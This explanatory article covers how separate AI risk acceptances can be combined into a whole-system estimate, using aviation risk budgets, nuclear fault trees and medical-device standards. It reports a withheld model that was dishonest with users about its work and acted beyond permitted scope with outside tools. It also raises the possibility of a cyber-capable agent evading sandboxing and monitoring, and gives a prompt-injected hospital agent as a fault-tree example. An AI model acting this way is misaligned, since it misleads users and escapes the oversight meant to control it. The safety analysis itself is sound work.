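# Combining Many Small Accepted Risks into an Overall Safety Estimate for an AI System

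## Component checks and the question about the whole system

Risk aggregation is the step of a safety assessment that combines judgements about separate dangers into one judgement about the whole system. Nuclear engineers routinely estimate how often a plant will have a serious accident from estimates of how often its pumps, valves and operators fail. The practice is much newer for general-purpose AI models, which run chatbots and carry out computer tasks for users. Their developers test them heavily, but mostly piece by piece. One team checks whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, another measures how many dangerous requests get past a filter, and for each danger someone decides that the remaining risk is small enough to go ahead.

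A component-level risk acceptance is a decision to accept the risk from one evaluation result, one safeguard or one remaining hazard. People outside the company usually want to know how likely the whole deployed system is to cause a given harm over a given period. An answer to that question, in numbers or in words, is a system-level risk estimate. It is not obvious how to derive this estimate from the component-level decisions, even when each of them was made carefully.

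### What a developer accepts before a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas in which a model could contribute to severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Each area has its own threat model and its own two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, and Critical if, for instance, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. A model needs adequate safeguards before release if it reaches High, and while still in development if it reaches Critical.

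A safeguard is anything meant to stop a harm, such as training that teaches the model to refuse, a classifier (a second program that sorts harmful text from harmless), a rule filter, a monitor or a human reviewer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's safeguards by stage. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). When its own staff start to use a model, it tests and closely monitors the model's behaviour, and for the public release it adds protections against misuse. No safeguard catches everything. A safeguard's miss rate is the share of harmful cases it fails to stop, and a developer who relies on the safeguard has accepted that rate, whether or not anyone recorded it.

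The risk that remains after all this is the residual risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, commits the company to release a model only if the residual risk is within acceptable levels, with a margin for error. The company must also record why the risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. OpenAI assesses each category of risk separately, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. For cyberattacks, it has detailed tiers of capability to test against. For harmful manipulation, such as influence operations run with a model's help, OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. So OpenAI can release a model after testing one residual risk at length while relying largely on a plan to monitor another.

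Suppose a criminal wants to use a model to break into a hospital's network and lock its records for ransom. The hazard is the source of possible harm, which here is the model's ability to write working attack code. The pathway is the route from a starting event to the harm. In this case, the criminal sends a request, the model complies, the code works, the hospital's defences fail, and patients go untreated. Other pathways may lead to the same harm, such as an AI agent on a hospital computer opening a malicious email. Exposure is how many times, or for how long, the system meets conditions in which it could fail. Here it is the number of such requests in a year.

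*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows international safety standards in defining risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and its severity. Risk can fall while the hazard stays the same. For example, a model that could write attack code is still a hazard if it runs only on a disconnected computer in a locked room, but there is almost no exposure to it.

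### A check that stopped a release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex because of a component check of this kind. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, in the words quoted by Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had regressed from its predecessor in two areas, as Zeff reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The first was deception, because the model was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. The second was what OpenAI calls scope authorization. The model would continue with a task without asking permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.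 Both results came from alignment tests, which measure how well a model does what people want.

OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.1 Astra, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so (*Path to Astra*). With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI called for stronger safeguards and launched the model that same month, a few weeks before cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and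 accessed apps*).

OpenAI therefore released a model above its highest capability threshold but withheld a successor that scored poorly on honesty and restraint. These decisions need not conflict. A capability threshold determines which safeguards the developer must build, and OpenAI judged that it could build them. The alignment results concerned the successor's own conduct, which is itself one of the things that keep a capable model from causing harm.

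Jain's reasons were also limited, because "worse than the last model" shows that risk has increased but not how high it is. That was enough for a refusal, since one bad component can keep a model back without anyone adding up the risks. A release is harder to justify this way because it depends on all the components together.

### A threshold, a rate and a decision

People can easily confuse three different kinds of claim: that the model stayed below a threshold, that a filter missed 1% of harmful requests, and that the risk is acceptable.

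Staying below a threshold is a result on a capability test, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that such tests measure what a model can do, not the risk it poses. OpenAI says a model "passes" an evaluation when it scores well enough to suggest danger. From here on, "passing" a safety check has its ordinary meaning, that the model turned out to be harmless. OpenAI also treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools and techniques may later draw more out of the same model. It has sometimes acted as though a model had reached a threshold when it could not rule that out.

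Estimating harm from a miss rate requires knowing the exposure, which here is the number of harmful requests that arrive. The filter that misses 1% of harmful requests lets through about 100 a year if 10,000 arrive, and about 100,000 if 10 million arrive. Neither figure is the number of people hurt, because a criminal who gets an answer still has to make the attack work. The 1% was also measured on requests the testers tried, which may not resemble the ones that arrive later.

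Accepting a risk is a decision that particular people make. In the procedure that OpenAI describes, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Nobody could infer their decision from a miss rate alone, because a 1% miss rate might be tolerable for requests to write insults and intolerable for requests to make nerve agents. So when a developer reports that it has accepted a risk, readers learn that it judged the risk acceptable, but not how large the risk is.

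### Adding risks and multiplying miss rates

Most attempts to estimate a whole system's risk from its parts use two operations. Risks add when any one of several pathways is enough to cause the harm. Miss rates multiply when every safeguard must fail before the harm can happen, provided that the failures are independent, meaning that knowing one happened does not change the probability of another. Engineers represent both operations in fault trees, which are diagrams that trace a harm back to basic failures.

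If safeguards fail independently, multiplying their miss rates gives the joint miss rate, which is the share of harmful cases that all of them fail to stop. For example, if a model receives 1,000 harmful requests and its refusal training misses 10% of them, it answers 100. A classifier with a 5% miss rate then inspects those answers. If its failures are independent of the model's, it misses 5 of the 100, so the joint miss rate is 5 in 1,000, or 0.5%.

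The estimate changes if the two safeguards don't fail independently. The classifier alone would have missed 50 of the 1,000 requests. The disguised wording that fools the model may also fool the classifier, so that all 50 are among the 100 that got past the refusal training. In that case 50 requests get through both safeguards, and the joint miss rate is 5%, ten times the earlier figure, although each safeguard's own miss rate is unchanged. The refusal training has added no protection, since the classifier alone would have let through the same 50.

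One failure could bring on others. OpenAI gives the example of a model with strong cyber skills that can also act on its own for long stretches. Such a model might get around sandboxing and monitoring, and so compromise the company's ability to track and mitigate all the other risks.

To see how small risks add up, suppose a developer has found 100 pathways to serious harm and has reviewed and accepted each one individually. Each has a 0.1% chance of causing that harm in a given year, and so a 99.9% chance of not causing it. If the pathways are independent, the chance that none of them causes serious harm that year is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%. The chance of at least one serious harm is therefore about 9.5%. If the risks stayed the same each year and the years were also independent, the chance over ten years would be about 63%.

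The chance of at least one harm in a year depends on how the pathways relate to each other, but it always lies between 0.1% and 10%. It reaches 10%, the sum of the hundred risks, only if no two harms ever happen in the same year. It falls to 0.1% if all hundred always happen together. The average number of harms per year is one tenth in every case, so in that last case a year with harm comes once in a thousand years but brings all hundred.

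Dependence can therefore lower or raise the overall risk. When pathways to harm tend to occur together, it is less likely that anything goes wrong in a given year, but when safeguards tend to fail together, a harmful case is more likely to get through. Assuming independence everywhere for lack of better information is therefore neither cautious nor neutral.

### From the parts to the whole

Older industries usually address the safety of a whole system with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to advanced AI. Under its definition, the developer must show that the probability of a catastrophe during a fixed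 period of deployment is below some acceptable threshold, such as 0.1%. The developer first argues that each subsystem, such as an AI agent together with the classifier that monitors it, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. It then looks for ways subsystems could cause one by interacting. It can also assign a probability to each claim in the argument and combine these into an overall figure.

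The 0.1% limit applies to the entire system. A developer that allowed a 0.1% risk for each of a hundred pathways could face a total risk of nearly 10%, almost a hundred times the limit. To be sure of staying within 0.1% overall without knowing how the pathways relate, it would have to reduce the average risk per pathway to one in 100,000.

Feakins and colleagues doubt that AI safety cases have so far borrowed the right part of the tradition, because they think these cases mostly amount to the developer having found no problems at the point of deployment. Aircraft engines, they say, are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and test flights without a crash are only one step in the argument. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges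 how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

AI developers still accept risks one at a time. Ziosi and colleagues reviewed developers' safety frameworks and found that the step of combining individual risks, and the criteria for accepting the total, were "often absent or left implicit". Suppose a developer's model has passed every evaluation, its staff have measured the miss rate of every safeguard, and someone with authority and good reasons has accepted each residual risk. Can anyone combine those judgements into a credible estimate of the risk from the whole system that people will use?

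## Accepting risks one at a time and accepting their total

A hundred risks can each be small enough to accept while their total is too large, and reviewing them one at a time doesn't require counting them. *A Risk Aggregation Approach to Support Risk Assessment* (Barker, Groom and Hogan, 2025) makes this point about warships, whose safety assessors usually place each risk on a grid of likelihood against severity. Every risk can fall in a tolerable square even when the ship as a whole is intolerably dangerous to its crew. British defence guidance therefore tells officials to look at the whole system, so that one project does not use up the entire risk budget, which is the limit on total risk. Dividing that limit among the parts is called apportionment.

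### How an airliner's budget became one in a billion

The best-known risk budget covers the systems of an airliner. British regulators drew it up in the 1960s for Concorde, and the US Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), includes an account of their reasoning. The regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of these. So they decided that all of Concorde's system failures together should cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million flight hours.

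This limit applied to the total risk, so to show that a design met it, a manufacturer would have had to analyse every hazard numerically and add up the results. Regulators came to see this as onerous and somewhat impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions. A failure condition is a dangerous state of the aircraft, such as the loss of all pitch control, that various combinations of faults might cause. Dividing one in 10 million equally among 100 conditions gave each a limit of one in a billion per flight hour, which an engineer could check for one condition without knowing anything about the others.

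Of these steps, only the overall accident rate describes how often aircraft crashed, and it was an order-of-magnitude figure. The 10% share was a rough estimate, and requiring a new design to do no worse than this record was a policy choice. The 100 conditions and the equal split are conventions. According to the training company Sassofia's (2024) restatement of the European guidance, regulators assumed the figure of 100 "arbitrarily".

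If these conventions are wrong, the total risk could be higher than intended. An aircraft with 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at its limit, would have three times the intended total. The FAA also accepts a calculated figure up to three times the limit as "on the order of" one in a billion. If all 300 conditions used that allowance, the total would reach nine in 10 million, nearly the rate for severe accidents from all causes that the British started with. Real aircraft are presumably far below this total, because many conditions will fall well below their limits. The FAA does not treat the figures as accident-rate goals, and it has kept them because aircraft designed under the guidance have been acceptably safe in service.

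The total risk from many conditions is easy to underestimate when each one is very unlikely. The FAA calls a condition with a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody should expect it during the whole operating life of all aircraft of that type. Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly 2,500 hours a year for 20 years, for a total of 50 million hours. A given condition then has about a 5% chance of ever causing a catastrophe. A hundred such conditions would cause five catastrophes on average, even though nobody should expect any particular condition to cause one.

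The FAA doesn't rely on the division alone. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely it is. Meeting the numerical limit is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. In the process the FAA outlines, the manufacturer also reviews the assessments of the separate systems together to verify that the aircraft as a whole meets the requirements.

Regulators have since extended the one-in-a-billion figure to machines it was not derived for. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the European regulator EASA plans to apply it to electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry passengers over cities. The same limit per condition implies a stricter total for an aircraft with far fewer than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and a looser total for one with more. In one version of its design rules, Britain's Military Aviation Authority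 (MAA) instead limited the total directly, to one aircraft lost to technical faults per million flying hours. A limit of this kind does not depend on a guess about the number of conditions, but it requires somebody to add up the risks, which the Concorde regulators wanted to avoid.

### Keeping a running balance for a nuclear plant

US nuclear regulators face a situation closer to an AI developer's, because the plant is already running and its owner keeps wanting to change it. For example, the owner might ask to test some valves less often, which saves money but adds a little risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on such requests is *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). Its main measure is core-damage frequency, the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that would damage the reactor core. How the regulator treats a request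 depends on both the increase in this frequency and the plant's total.

| Increase in core-damage frequency, per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers it without requiring a calculation of the plant's total, unless there are signs that the total is well above 1 in 10,000 |
| Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the owner can reasonably show that the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
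| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

An increase of five in a million may therefore be acceptable at one plant and unacceptable at another, even if both make the same change to their equipment. The limit on the total derives from the NRC's safety goals, which cap the risk from nuclear power at a tenth of a percent of the other risks the public faces.

The first row is open to abuse. The owner of a plant at 5 in 100,000 could make 50 separate changes, each adding just under one in a million, and reach almost 1 in 10,000 without ever having to calculate the total. To guard against this, the NRC asks owners to track the cumulative effect of their changes. The risk model behind each new request should ideally include the effects of all earlier changes. If it doesn't, the owner should list the missing changes with the calculated effect of each. The NRC also wants evidence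 that owners use these models to reduce risk as well as to justify increases.

Owners may bundle several changes into one request, and the NRC then reviews both the individual changes and their combined risk. Even if the total falls, an owner may not offset a higher risk from fairly likely events, such as a burst steam-generator tube, with improvements against unlikely ones, such as earthquakes. One reason for caution may be that some parts of the total are less reliable than others. The NRC points out that analysts study the large contributors in detail and tend to treat the small ones more conservatively, so a total can mix realistic figures with deliberately pessimistic ones. The NRC calls its boundaries approximate and reviews a request more intensively the closer the result comes to a boundary.

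The NRC considered a more generous policy and rejected it. The agency allows only small increases in risk because the estimates are uncertain and new safety issues keep appearing, even in a mature industry.

### Medical devices, and harms of different kinds

Both of these methods need numbers, which makers of medical devices often lack. Under ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices, the manufacturer instead first decides whether the residual risk from each hazard is acceptable. After putting all the safeguards in place, it must separately judge the overall residual risk against the device's medical benefits, using a method and criteria that it chose in advance. The criteria for the overall risk may differ from those for individual hazards.

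The total risk can be unacceptable even if each risk was acceptable on its own. For example, the maker of an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein, might add separate alarms for air in the tube, a blockage, a weak battery and other faults. Each alarm reduces the risk it addresses. But on a ward with twenty such pumps, the nurses may hear so many alarms that they start to mute them. Adding up the separate risk estimates would not reveal this, because each estimate assumes that a nurse responds.

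The manufacturer also has to weigh different kinds of harm against each other, such as a burn, a missed diagnosis and a death. Barker and colleagues show what it takes to put such things on one scale. They use a formula called the risk integral,

RI = Σ f × N^a

where f is the frequency of each kind of accident, N is the number of deaths it causes, and a is a number above 1 that gives large accidents extra weight. Britain's safety regulator recommends 1.4. At that value, one accident with 100 deaths counts for about 630, whereas 100 accidents with one death each count for 100. Injuries enter as fractions of a death, so that an injury in the "marginal" class counts as between a hundredth and a tenth. Barker and colleagues regard these exchange rates as policy decisions that no individual assessor should make, and they warn that the total depends heavily on them.

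There is a reasonable case against producing a single total. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, banks combined the default risks of many loans with a formula that gave one convenient figure but hid how strongly the defaults depended on each other. Barker and colleagues discuss this example at length and quote a general rule to "avoid the need for aggregation". They still favour aggregating, to support the detailed assessments rather than replace them. That seems right, since whoever decides to go ahead accepts the total whether or not anyone has estimated it.

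### Who has to judge the total for AI

The EU's AI Act takes the medical-device approach. Article 9(5) requires that both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk of the system be acceptable. This requirement covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess credit. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied it to most such systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, to December 2027 at the latest for sensitive uses like these and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

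A general-purpose model is not in itself a high-risk system under the Act, and separate rules apply to it. Developers of the most capable models can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Under the Code, a developer must decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable and whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable, using criteria it chooses itself. It must also leave a safety margin, which Ziosi and colleagues describe as covering the possibility that the model might become more capable after the assessment, that the tests might have failed to draw out what it can do, and that users might get round the safeguards.

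The Code sets no numerical limit for the total risk and lets developers express risks in words such as "moderate", which makes the overall judgement hard to check. If the risk from cyberattacks is moderate and the risk from biological weapons is low, their combined level cannot be calculated. The international standard on risk assessment techniques, which Barker and colleagues quote, warns that qualitative measures "cannot be directly aggregated".

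Companies' own frameworks have mostly addressed individual risks rather than their total. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* surveyed the frameworks of the industry body's six members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The members set separate thresholds for each area of danger, and the survey describes no limit on the total risk across areas. That fits the gap Ziosi and colleagues found in developers' frameworks in 2026.

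Part of the reason is that the harms differ. Ziosi and colleagues list financial losses from cyberattacks, deaths from weapons, the erosion of public trust and violations of rights, and they doubt that a common scale exists for them. They also leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable, though OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that it can. The frameworks give little guidance on the harder case, where a model's risks are all just below their limits.

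### Comparing a model with what is already available

Many developers assess how much a model adds to existing risk, which they call its marginal risk, rather than how large the risk is in absolute terms. If anyone can find a recipe for a poison with a search engine, a chatbot that repeats the recipe adds little risk. In June 2025, Meta looked for "net new" outcomes that existing tools could not achieve, and Amazon looked for a material improvement on public research and existing tools.

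There is a good case for this baseline. Withholding a model protects nobody if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a developer who keeps to a fixed historical standard may fall behind less careful competitors, and that threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI. A limit set in 2023 could therefore become impossible to meet through no fault of the developer.

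The Forum itself raises the objection that many small increments can add up to a large one, which it calls "risk creep". Suppose developers accept any model that raises the risk of a serious attack by no more than 5% over what is already available. Each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next. If each adds the full 5%, the risk after 20 releases would be 1.05^20, or about 2.65 times its starting level, and every release would have passed. If the 5% limit applied to the total increase since the starting point, the second release would fail. Tests with an error of 10% either way would also have trouble detecting any single 5% increase.

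Risk can also go uncounted when two developers each treat the other's release as part of the baseline. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious attack is 1% if no company releases a certain kind of model and 3% if one or more companies do. If each of two companies expects the other to release, each correctly calculates that its own marginal risk is zero. Both then release, and the risk triples without the increase appearing in either company's assessment. Marginal risk is the right measure for deciding whether one company's restraint would help, but the public needs to know the total risk to judge whether it is acceptable.

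Some of the 2025 frameworks had partial defences against this. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model's risk, before accounting for safeguards. It could still reconsider the safeguards it required if a competitor reached the same capability without equivalent protection, though it promised to remain more cautious than that competitor. OpenAI could relax its requirements in similar circumstances, but only after confirming that this would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and it had to announce the change publicly. OpenAI's condition tests for a further rise from whatever level the overall risk has reached, and sets no ceiling on that level.

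Developers also disagree about what to compare a model with. The baselines Ziosi and colleagues found included human performance, an earlier state of the world, competitors' models and a company's own previous model. OpenAI used the last of these when it found GPT-6.1 Astra less honest than its predecessor. Comparing a model with the previous one can prevent creep if the company permits no worsening. European transport regulators similarly require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Even then, the number of accidents can grow because people may use the safer system more.

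### Adding up across companies

Older industries have not solved this last part either. The FAA's aim was that a catastrophic failure condition should never occur on any airliner, but in practice it checks each manufacturer's application separately. The NRC also applies its limits to each plant separately. If a hundred reactors each had the guideline risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, they would have one core-damage accident per century on average, and the guidance on plant changes sets no limit on that combined rate.

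These industries do have a regulator that publishes fixed limits for everyone. An outsider can multiply the risk limit for one reactor by the number of reactors to estimate the total risk the country has accepted. The same calculation does not work for AI models if each developer's limit changes in response to other developers' releases.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to safeguards at least as strict as the current industry norm and share enough information for others to check that they comply. This would discourage companies from undercutting each other on safety. But it would not keep the total risk constant, because a more capable model can do more harm when the same safeguards fail.

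## How fault trees combine separate failure rates

Nuclear regulators can limit the frequency of core damage only because engineers can estimate it. Most plants never have such an accident, so engineers use a fault tree to calculate its frequency from the failure rates of the plant's parts. In principle, a fault tree can also combine the miss rates of a chatbot's safeguards into an estimate of the risk the chatbot poses.

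### Working back from the harm

An analyst starts by precisely describing the harm, which engineers call the top event. In the hospital example, this might be an attack that relies on a company's AI model and shuts down a hospital's computers within a year of the model's release. The analyst then looks for the immediate causes, then for their causes, and stops at basic events, which are failures or circumstances simple enough to have their own probabilities.

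Gates connect the levels. Any one of the events under an OR gate is enough for the event above to happen, while an AND gate requires all of them. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) gives a way to tell the two apart. The events under an OR gate are more specific versions of the event above, while the events under an AND gate jointly cause it. An attack through a stolen account is one kind of attack on the hospital, so it goes under an OR gate. The theft goes under an AND gate, because it does no damage unless other things also go wrong.

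The tree below has three pathways, with invented probabilities for one year. An OR gate joins the pathways, and an AND gate joins the basic events within each. For simplicity, the criminal in the first pathway makes only one request.

| Pathway | Basic events that must all happen | Product |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal gets attack code from the public chatbot | A criminal asks for it (20%); a classifier that reads requests misses it (10%); refusal training misses it (10%); a classifier that reads answers misses it (5%); the hospital's defences fail (50%) | 0.005% |
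| A criminal uses the account of a security researcher, for whom the company has relaxed its safeguards | A criminal takes over the account (1%); the company's account monitor misses this (10%); the hospital's defences fail (50%) | 0.05% |
| A criminal hijacks an AI agent inside the hospital | The agent opens an email with hidden instructions (2%); it follows them (10%); a permission check lets the action through (10%) | 0.02% |

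Each row is a minimal cut set, a smallest set of failures that is enough to cause the harm. If any one event in the row doesn't happen, the attack fails by that route. The FAA's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe means that every minimal cut set must contain at least two failures. Real trees can have more than a million minimal cut sets, according to Stamatelatos and colleagues, and the software usually drops the least likely ones.

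The failure of the hospital's defences appears in two rows, and the analyst must give it the same name in both. Otherwise the software treats it as two separate failures, and under an AND gate the harm would seem much less likely than it is.

To get the probability of the top event, the analyst multiplies within each minimal cut set and adds the results:

P(top event) ≈ Σ P(minimal cut set)

Here the sum is 0.075%, or about one chance in 1,300. This sum, called the rare-event approximation, is slightly too high because it double-counts years when two pathways both lead to an attack. If the basic events are independent, the exact figure is 0.07498%. The approximation is good to within about 10% when the basic events have probabilities below 0.1, but it fails badly for common events. Twenty independent pathways with a 10% chance each would add up to 200%, although the true chance that at least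 one leads to an attack is 88%.

### Finding the failures that matter most

Engineers use several importance measures to find which failures in the same tree contribute most to the risk. The Fussell–Vesely importance of a failure is the share of the total risk that comes from cut sets containing it. Risk reduction worth is how much the total would fall if the failure never happened, and risk achievement worth is how much it would rise if the failure were certain.

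| Failure | Share of the total | Total if it never happens | Total if it always happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request classifier misses | 7% | 0.070% | 0.120% |
| Answer classifier misses | 7% | 0.070% | 0.170% |
| Account monitor misses | 67% | 0.025% | 0.525% |
| Permission check fails | 27% | 0.055% | 0.255% |
| Hospital's defences fail | 73% | 0.020% | 0.130% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because several failures belong to the same cut set. A fourth measure, Birnbaum's, is the difference between the last two columns and gives the effect of a small improvement. For the account monitor the difference is 0.5 percentage points, so cutting its miss rate from 10% to 5% would lower the overall risk by a twentieth of that, or 0.025 points. A perfect request classifier would lower it by only 0.005 points. On these numbers, the developer should work on the account monitor before adding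 another classifier.

Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in many past analyses, fewer than 20% of the basic events accounted for more than 90% of the risk. The events' contributions often differed so much that their ranking hardly depended on precise data. This is a good reason to build a fault tree even if nobody trusts its estimate of the total risk.

### Working forward from a request

An event tree runs in the opposite direction. It starts from an initiating event, such as a criminal's request, and follows it through each safeguard to every possible outcome, harmful or not. Suppose 10,000 requests for attack code arrive. The request classifier stops 9,000, refusal training stops 900 of the remaining 1,000, and the answer classifier stops 95 of the remaining 100, so five answers reach the people who asked.

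At each branch, the analyst needs the probability of failure given everything that has already happened. In this example, it is the answer classifier's miss rate on the 100 cases that got past the other two safeguards, which may be higher than its miss rate on all 10,000. The analyst needs the same information for a fault tree, but the event tree makes this easier to notice.

Analysts often use event trees and fault trees together. An event tree sets out how an accident could unfold, and a fault tree gives the chance of failure at one of the event tree's branches, such as the loss of emergency cooling. The complete diagram for a real plant would have perhaps billions of routes through it, and both methods isolate a part small enough to analyse.

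### The Reactor Safety Study

Fault trees came out of American aerospace and missile programmes in the early 1960s. Early in the Apollo project, someone calculated the probability of sending astronauts to the moon and returning them safely. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, the answer was so low that it discouraged NASA from using numerical risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

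The first large-scale application was in the nuclear industry, in the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). No commercial reactor had ever had a core melt, so the study team calculated its probability from component failure rates and expert judgement. They put the uncertainty in their result at a factor of five. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) reviewed the study in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. They found the method sound but the error bounds "greatly understated", though they could not say by how much, or whether the study's estimate was too high or too low.

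They found errors in both directions. The study took little account of operators' ability to improvise during an accident, which made the risk look higher. It also dealt poorly with shared causes of failure, which may have made the risk look lower. The team had examined only two reactors in detail before extending the results to 98 others, without estimating how much uncertainty this added. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that core melt was much rarer than experience alone had established.

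The campaign group WISE quotes the NRC's response, which said that the agency did not regard the study's figure for the overall risk as reliable. But the NRC kept the method, and in 1981 it published a handbook on fault trees, citing the reviewers' advice to use them more widely. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a reply from the engineering contractor Science Applications, Inc., argued that the study had most likely overstated the average risk by a factor of 12, but also that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. So critics and defenders agreed that the study had been overconfident, even though they disagreed about the direction of the error.

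The reviewers were harshest about a calculation for control rods, which shut a reactor down. The study team needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 tries. If the rods failed independently, all three would fail once in a trillion tries. If one failure in a hundred also made the other two rods fail, the figure would be once in a million. The team took the geometric mean of these two figures and got one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given roughly one in a million. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". They preferred to give bounds rather than a single figure where the data are too thin to settle such a question.

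### Bounds that do not assume independence

The French mathematician Maurice Fréchet published the relevant bounds in 1935, as Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, recount. If n events have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and nothing is known about how they depend on each other, then:

AND gate: max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all happen) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

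OR gate: max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one happens) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)

Ferson and colleagues illustrate this by drawing two events as shapes, of area 0.29 and 0.22, inside a square of area 1. The area where the shapes overlap is the probability that both events happen. This overlap is zero if the shapes are apart and 0.22 if the smaller lies inside the larger. Independence is the special case in which the overlap is 0.29 × 0.22, or about 0.064.

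If the chatbot's three safeguards fail independently, their joint miss rate is 10% × 10% × 5%, or 0.05%. Without independence, it could be as high as 5%, a hundred times more, because the three together cannot miss more cases than the best one misses alone. The individual miss rates are consistent with both figures.

The developer could narrow this range by measuring the safeguards together. *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) gives the general rule as P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). So the developer needs the first safeguard's miss rate, the second's miss rate on the cases the first missed, and the third's miss rate on the cases both missed.

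Assuming independence is much safer for an OR gate than for an AND gate. The combined risk of the three chatbot pathways must lie between 0.05%, the risk of the largest, and 0.075%, their sum. Assuming independence gives almost exactly 0.075%, the most pessimistic answer possible. The joint miss rate of the three safeguards can be anywhere from zero to 5%, and assuming independence gives a figure close to zero, the most optimistic answer possible.

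If the three safeguards miss together 5% of the time, the first pathway's risk rises from 0.005% to 0.5%, and the total rises from 0.075% to 0.57%. The first pathway then accounts for 88% of the total, up from 7%. The ranking of failures may stay the same when miss rates are imprecise, as Stamatelatos and colleagues found, but a mistake about dependence changes it. Here, the mistake would have led the developer to give priority to the account monitor when most of the risk was in the first pathway.

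### Safeguards in a cascade

So far, any one of the chatbot's safeguards could stop a request by itself. Many developers instead save money by arranging classifiers in a cascade, where a cheap classifier checks every request and an expensive one checks only what the cheap one flags. The system blocks a request only if both flag it, so a miss by either classifier lets a harmful request through. The misses therefore belong under an OR gate, and when both miss rates are small, the cascade's miss rate is roughly their sum.

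Suppose the cheap classifier misses 10% of harmful requests and the expensive one misses 5%. If their misses are independent, the cascade catches 90% × 95%, or 85.5%, of harmful requests and misses 14.5%. If both classifiers instead read every request and either could block it, the miss rate would be 0.5% under the same assumption. The cascade misses more even if the misses are dependent, because its miss rate must be between 10% and 15%, while the side-by-side arrangement's must be between zero and 5%.

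In return, the developer gets fewer false alarms and lower costs. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for testing computer defences, sets out the arithmetic. In a cascade with independent errors, the false-alarm rates multiply just as the detection rates do. If each of two classifiers wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, a cascade blocks about 1,000 out of 10 million, while the same two side by side would block about 199,000. Much of this advantage disappears if both classifiers come from the same family of models, because they then tend to make the same mistakes.

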